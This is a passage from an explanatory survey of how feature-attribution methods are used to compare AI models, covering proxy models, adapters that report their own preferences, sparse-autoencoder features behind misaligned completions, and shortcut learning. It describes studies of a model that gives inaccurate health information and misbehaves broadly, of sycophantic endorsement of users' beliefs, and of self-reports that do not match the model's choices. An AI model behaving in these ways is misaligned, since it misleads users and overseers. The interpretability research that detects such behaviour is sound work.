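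Another possible comparison is with how well B's own explanations predict B. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used small language models to explain larger ones such as GPT-4o. They computed scores with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They then tested how accurately the small model's explanation predicted the large model's answers to altered prompts. The small model's explanation was over 90% as accurate as the large model's own and cost 88.2% less.

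Since Shapley values are complete, the Kernel SHAP results come closer than the Meta study to testing complete attributions across models. The 90% figure is hard to interpret, though, because the method uses a small model's explanation only when both models give the same answer to the original prompt. If the large model kept that answer for nine out of ten altered prompts, a rule that always predicted it would be 90% accurate without any explanation. The comparison would need such a rule as a baseline. The explanations were still useful for shortening GPT-4o's prompts without a loss of performance.

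### When an open model is a good guide

An average over prompts can hide large differences in how well model A represents model B. Chlenski and colleagues looked for prompts on which Qwen 2.5 14B is a reliable proxy for GPT-4o. They ranked the BoolQ prompts by the strongest support that any one passage sentence gave to Qwen's answer, which can be measured without access to GPT-4o.

The sentence with the largest effect in Qwen also had the largest effect in GPT-4o for 82% of prompts in the top third and 47% of the rest. In the top third, a sentence chosen at random would match GPT-4o's top sentence 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. The $r^2$ between the two models' effects for passage sentences was 0.57 in the top third and 0.14 elsewhere. Across six hosted models, the top sentence matched Qwen's for 76–86% of prompts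 in the top third, similar to the median of 78% between pairs of hosted models.

Qwen's confidence in its answer did not work as a substitute for this measure. Across the six models, the median match was 57% on the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the rest. A model can be highly confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence. This is common when the correct answer is "false", since the passage may never state the claim. Qwen answered "true" on more than four-fifths of the prompts in the most confident third.

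The method also works poorly when a hosted model gives a wrong answer but Qwen answers correctly, and these are the errors that an auditor might most want to explain. In the top third, the two models' top sentences matched for only 40–49% of these prompts, compared with 66–80% of prompts where both models gave the same wrong answer.

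## Comparing attributions between models that differ in a known way

In another kind of cross-model comparison, the researcher trains two models that differ in one known respect, predicts how their attributions should differ, and then computes both sets to check the prediction.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early version of this test. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore give the object's pixels higher scores in the object network than in the scene network.

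Completeness doesn't guarantee this. For models A and B with the same input and baseline, it fixes only the sum of the differences between their attributions:

$$\sum_i \big(\mathrm{IG}^B_i - \mathrm{IG}^A_i\big) = \big(F_B(x) - F_B(x')\big) - \big(F_A(x) - F_A(x')\big).$$

Suppose both networks' outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input. The attributions to the object and the scene might be 0.9 and 0.1 in the first network and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second, which would pass the test. They might also be 0.5 each in both networks, which would fail it. In both cases, the differences between the two networks' attributions sum to zero.

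In a further experiment, Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers. In the first classifier's training pictures, a dog appeared in every example of one class; in the second's, it appeared in every example of two classes, and so on up to all ten. As more classes shared the dog, it became less useful for identifying the scene, and removing it generally reduced accuracy less. Scores from Grad-CAM, which rates image regions using the last convolutional layer, and from a method that rates whole concepts followed this trend closely. Scores from integrated gradients and the other methods changed much less. One possible reason is that a pixel's attribution includes its distance from the baseline as a factor, and this distance is the same in every model, so a bright dog can stand out in the attributions for all of them.

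A test that checked only the sum of the differences would be circular. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract model version A's scores from version B's and measure how far the sum of the differences is from the change in output, $F_B(x) - F_A(x)$. This does test additivity for the ablation effects they use. For integrated gradients, the equation above makes the error $|F_B(x') - F_A(x')|$, so it would measure only how much the two versions' outputs differ at the baseline.

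Another of their measures correlates the sum of the absolute differences in scores with the size of the change in output. If the attributions are complete, that sum can't be smaller than the size of the change in the output difference, so this correlation would also be partly circular.

### Adapters that report their own preferences

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compares language models that describe their own preferences accurately with models that don't. The researchers invented characters with hidden weights on five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. They trained adapters on Qwen3-32B to choose between two products as each character would, without stating the weights. They asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute in a separate prompt. A report is *faithful* if it matches the weights implied by the model's choices.

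Faithful reports appeared late in training. At checkpoint 1,000, the weights inferred from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the reported weights correlated at 0.25 with the inferred ones. At checkpoint 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers froze both checkpoints and trained a small second adapter on top of each, for a single character that neither checkpoint had seen. The two adapters formed a pair, with the same data, settings and starting weights. The main analysis uses 32 pairs in which both models chose well, but faithfulness was above 0.9 on the late checkpoint and below 0.3 on the early one.

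If a faithful model uses the same stored preference to choose and to report, the same parts of its small adapter should matter for both tasks. To test this, the researchers turned all the adapter's contributions up together, from off ($\beta = 0$) to on ($\beta = 1$), and used integrated gradients to divide up the resulting change in

$$L(\beta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_1 \,\|\, f_\beta\big).$$

Here $f_\beta$ is the model's set of next-word probabilities with the adapter at strength $\beta$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero exactly when they are equal, so $L(1) = 0$ and the attributions sum to $-L(0)$. The older method of multiplying slope by value would fail here, because $L$ is at its minimum when the adapter is fully on, so every slope there is zero and every attribution would be too.

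Each adapter then has one list of attributions for choosing, $a$, and one for reporting, $b$. The researchers measured their cosine similarity,

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no part matters for both tasks. Suppose an adapter has two parts and its attributions sum to −4 for each task. If they are $(-4, 0)$ both times, the similarity is 1. If they are $(-4, 0)$ for choosing and $(0, -4)$ for reporting, it is 0. Completeness allows both. (Two negative totals do push the similarity up a little. Shuffling the parts in this example would give 1/2 on average, but with a thousand parts and the effect still concentrated in one, it would give 1/1000.)

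The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. The difference comes from which of the adapter's layers mattered most for each task. In faithful models, layer 38 of 64 mattered most for both reporting and choosing. In unfaithful models, layer 38 still mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing.

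The measure separates the groups better than it separates individual models. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.10, so if both distributions were normal, a randomly chosen faithful model would have a higher similarity than a randomly chosen model from the other group about 82% of the time.

Attributions only estimate what each part does, so the researchers also intervened on the model. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their attributions on one task, switched on only the top few, and ran the model on the other task. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share of their full effect.

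But faithful adapters also recovered more when the researchers chose the matrices at random. The paper considers this consistent with more sharing of weights between tasks, which is doubtful because a random choice uses no information from the other task. The result shows only that a fraction of a faithful adapter produces more of the whole adapter's effect, for whatever reason. Some of the 8-to-12-fold advantage may have the same cause. A fairer measure of sharing would compare, within each adapter, rankings from the other task with rankings from the same task.

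### What else differs between the two groups

Every faithful model in the main comparison builds on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so the groups differ in how long the underlying model trained as well as in faithfulness. The confidence interval comes from resampling the 32 pairs, so it covers variation between characters but not between training runs, because all 64 models build on two checkpoints of a single run.

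The groups also have different baselines. With the small adapter off, only one of the models can already report faithfully on a hundred other characters, so the attributions divide up two different changes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which extends the method to inputs that cause one another, makes the related point that two models' attributions are comparable only under a shared explanation setup. In that case, this means assuming the same causes and effects among the inputs.

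For ten randomly chosen pairs, the difference was 0.21 (interval 0.09 to 0.33), so selecting the clearest pairs doesn't explain the result. However, the random pairs used the same two checkpoints.

A better control compares characters within one model. At checkpoint 1,000, faithfulness varied a good deal between the 100 training characters. Its correlation with attribution similarity was 0.197 (interval 0.006 to 0.375), which accounts for about 4% of the variance. The researchers call this a sign of life rather than a standalone finding. Most of the evidence from attributions therefore disappears once the checkpoint is held fixed, though the range of faithfulness is also less extreme than in the selected pairs.

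Other experiments in the paper, which don't use attributions, also suggest that where a model stores a preference affects whether it can report it. The 40-layer Qwen3-14B did not learn to report faithfully when the researchers trained adapters on all its layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers left faithfulness near zero or negative. In Gemma-4-31B, separate training runs produced a faithful adapter and an unfaithful one, and the faithful one again relied on earlier layers. Measuring attribution similarity in such runs would remove the difference in training time, although the runs also had different settings.

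Random variation also complicates these comparisons. The networks in the pools that Apicella and colleagues trained differed in their labels as well as their attributions. For up to about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at least two networks with similar accuracy gave different labels. Apicella and colleagues recommend training several models and reporting how much the attributions vary between them. For models that differ in a known way, this means including pairs that differ only in their random seeds. The difference in attributions between the groups is informative only if it is larger than the difference within these pairs.

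### Ranking features in one model and steering another

A known difference between models can also help after the attributions have been computed. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved much more broadly. They wanted to know which internal features caused the misbehavior. Each feature was a unit of a sparse autoencoder and corresponds to a direction $d_i$ in the model's activations.

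Their method is not integrated gradients but the older one of slope times value, with the feature's average as the baseline:

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a$ is the model's activity, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss, which is low when the model assigns a completion a high probability. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average. These autoencoders typically have two million features, too many to ablate one at a time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that integrated gradients could refine the estimate where the slope changes between $a$ and $\bar a$. The scores have no fixed total. If two features have the same direction, for example, each gets the full score.

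For 35 prompts, they sampled one misaligned completion and one aligned completion from the misaligned model, and subtracted each feature's score on the aligned completion from its score on the misaligned one. They kept the 100 features with the largest differences. They then *steered* with each feature, adding its direction to the model's activity or subtracting it, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. Many of the features made the misaligned model behave better when subtracted, and many made a separate, aligned model behave worse when added.

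Including the aligned model makes this a stronger test. Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model tests it in the same model used to compute the scores, and the feature might matter there only because of something peculiar to that model. The aligned model wasn't used to compute the scores, so their definition doesn't determine how it responds. The experiment also shows that a feature can produce the behaviour in a model that otherwise lacks it, as well as help sustain it in one that has it.

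For comparison, Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. Fewer of these could steer either model, and their average effect was smaller. They found the same pattern in a second case, using 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature scored highest in both cases. It is associated with provocative, over-the-top language, and adding it to the aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

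Steering success and attribution scores still measure slightly different things. An attribution is high only if the feature was active on the prompt, whereas steering can add a feature that was inactive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction, between features that *could* cause a completion and those that did. Steering with an outrage direction might make almost any model sound outrageous, including one whose original misbehaviour had another cause. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the steering effects with those of random features. Features with equally steep slopes that were inactive on the prompts would be a more informative comparison.

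### Three models to find a shortcut

A medical classifier might learn to recognise a disease partly by recognising the patient's sex, if the two were correlated in its training data. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) look for such shortcuts with a method called OSCAR, which compares three models. OSCAR computes attributions with Grad-CAM by default and uses other non-IG methods as checks. It discards negative scores and then uses only the ranking of image regions, so its results don't depend on completeness.

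In one experiment, the test model learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs of faces. All but 50 showed either a blond woman or a man who was not blond. A reference model learned the same task from more balanced data, and a third model learned to predict gender from that balanced data. If the test model uses gender as a shortcut, it should rank regions of the face the same way the gender model does.

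Both might rank regions alike merely because faces have informative and uninformative parts. OSCAR therefore measures a *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains after accounting for the reference model. If $r_{TG}$ is the correlation between the rankings of the test and gender models, and $r_{TR}$ and $r_{GR}$ are their correlations with the reference model, it equals

$$\frac{r_{TG} - r_{TR}\,r_{GR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TR}^2)(1-r_{GR}^2)}} .$$

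Suppose the test and gender models each correlate at 0.6 with the reference model. Their partial correlation is then 0 if they correlate at 0.36 with each other, and 0.375 if they correlate at 0.6.

With a grid of 16-by-16-pixel regions, the partial correlation was 0.96 for one architecture and 0.85 for another. For chest X-rays, where the shortcut was sex, it was 0.91 and 0.79. These values alone would be weak evidence, because the test model was trained on different images from the other two. Achara and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the shortcut gradually, raising the share of training pictures that broke the pattern to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces, while accuracy on the worst-served group rose. Differences between random seeds can't easily explain such a steady trend, and the correlations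 were also stable when the researchers retrained all three models with new seeds.

An ordinary test for information about gender would have missed the change, because both hair models contained it. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal activity of the biased and balanced models almost equally well, scoring 0.982 and 0.972, where 0.5 is chance. OSCAR's results suggest that only the biased model relied heavily on this information.

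Achara and colleagues then weakened the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and strengthened those linked to the task. In one face model, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 21% to 75%, while moving the same weights to random places left that group's accuracy at 21% on average. The X-ray models barely improved, and one got slightly worse.

The significance tests probably overstate significance. Grad-CAM maps for this kind of network start out coarse and are then enlarged, so neighbouring regions have similar scores. But OSCAR's test shuffles the regions one by one, which treats them as independent.

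### Models with identical behaviour

All these comparisons involve models that behave differently. Models that always give the same output also have the same input attributions, a property called implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this property because training can find different weights that compute the same function, and they thought it undesirable for attributions to depend on which weights it found. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives the same reason for requiring it of interaction scores, and points out that two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

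Hemmat and Fatemi's data include a simple example that uses ablation effects instead of attributions. Changing a nearest-neighbour classifier's search algorithm changes how it finds similar cases but not which ones it finds. The top ten features by ablation effect were the same before and after this change on all three datasets.

Agreement on a test set does not satisfy this condition. If two features are always equal in the data, the models $F = x_1$ and $F = x_2$ make the same predictions there. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, however, their attributions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Changing one feature alone would show that the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies this kind of disagreement between models with equivalent predictions. Input attributions can therefore reveal a shortcut that does not show up on ordinary test data, if the models would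 respond differently to some other input.

Input attributions can't reveal whether a model's report comes from the same internal source as its decision. Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two outputs, a decision and a report, both equal to $x$. It might compute both outputs from a single hidden unit, or each from its own copy of $x$. With baseline 0 and input 1, the input gets an attribution of 1 for each output in either network, although the attributions of the hidden units differ.

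| Hidden units | Attributions for the decision | Attributions for the report | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared copy: $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Two copies: $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = x$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Two copies, in rotated coordinates | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the second network again, but gives attributions for the combinations $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt2$ instead of the individual units. The two copies are always equal, so the second combination stays at zero and the first receives all the attribution for both outputs. Internal attributions can distinguish mechanisms that input attributions can't, but they depend on which internal parts one scores.

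Comparing internal attributions between separately trained networks is even harder, because unit 5 in one may not correspond to unit 5 in the other. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* avoids this problem. It compares the attributions for two tasks within each adapter, then compares only the resulting similarities between models. The adapters also attach to the same places in the same base model, so at least the choice of parts is the same for every model.

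In that study, one can tell the faithful models from the unfaithful ones by comparing each model's reports with its choices. Internal attributions would be needed to identify a model whose reports are accurate but come from a separate mechanism. The researchers suggest that some of their faithful adapters with low similarity may be such "correct confabulators". They have no independent way to identify one, so they can't yet test whether the similarity score would detect it.
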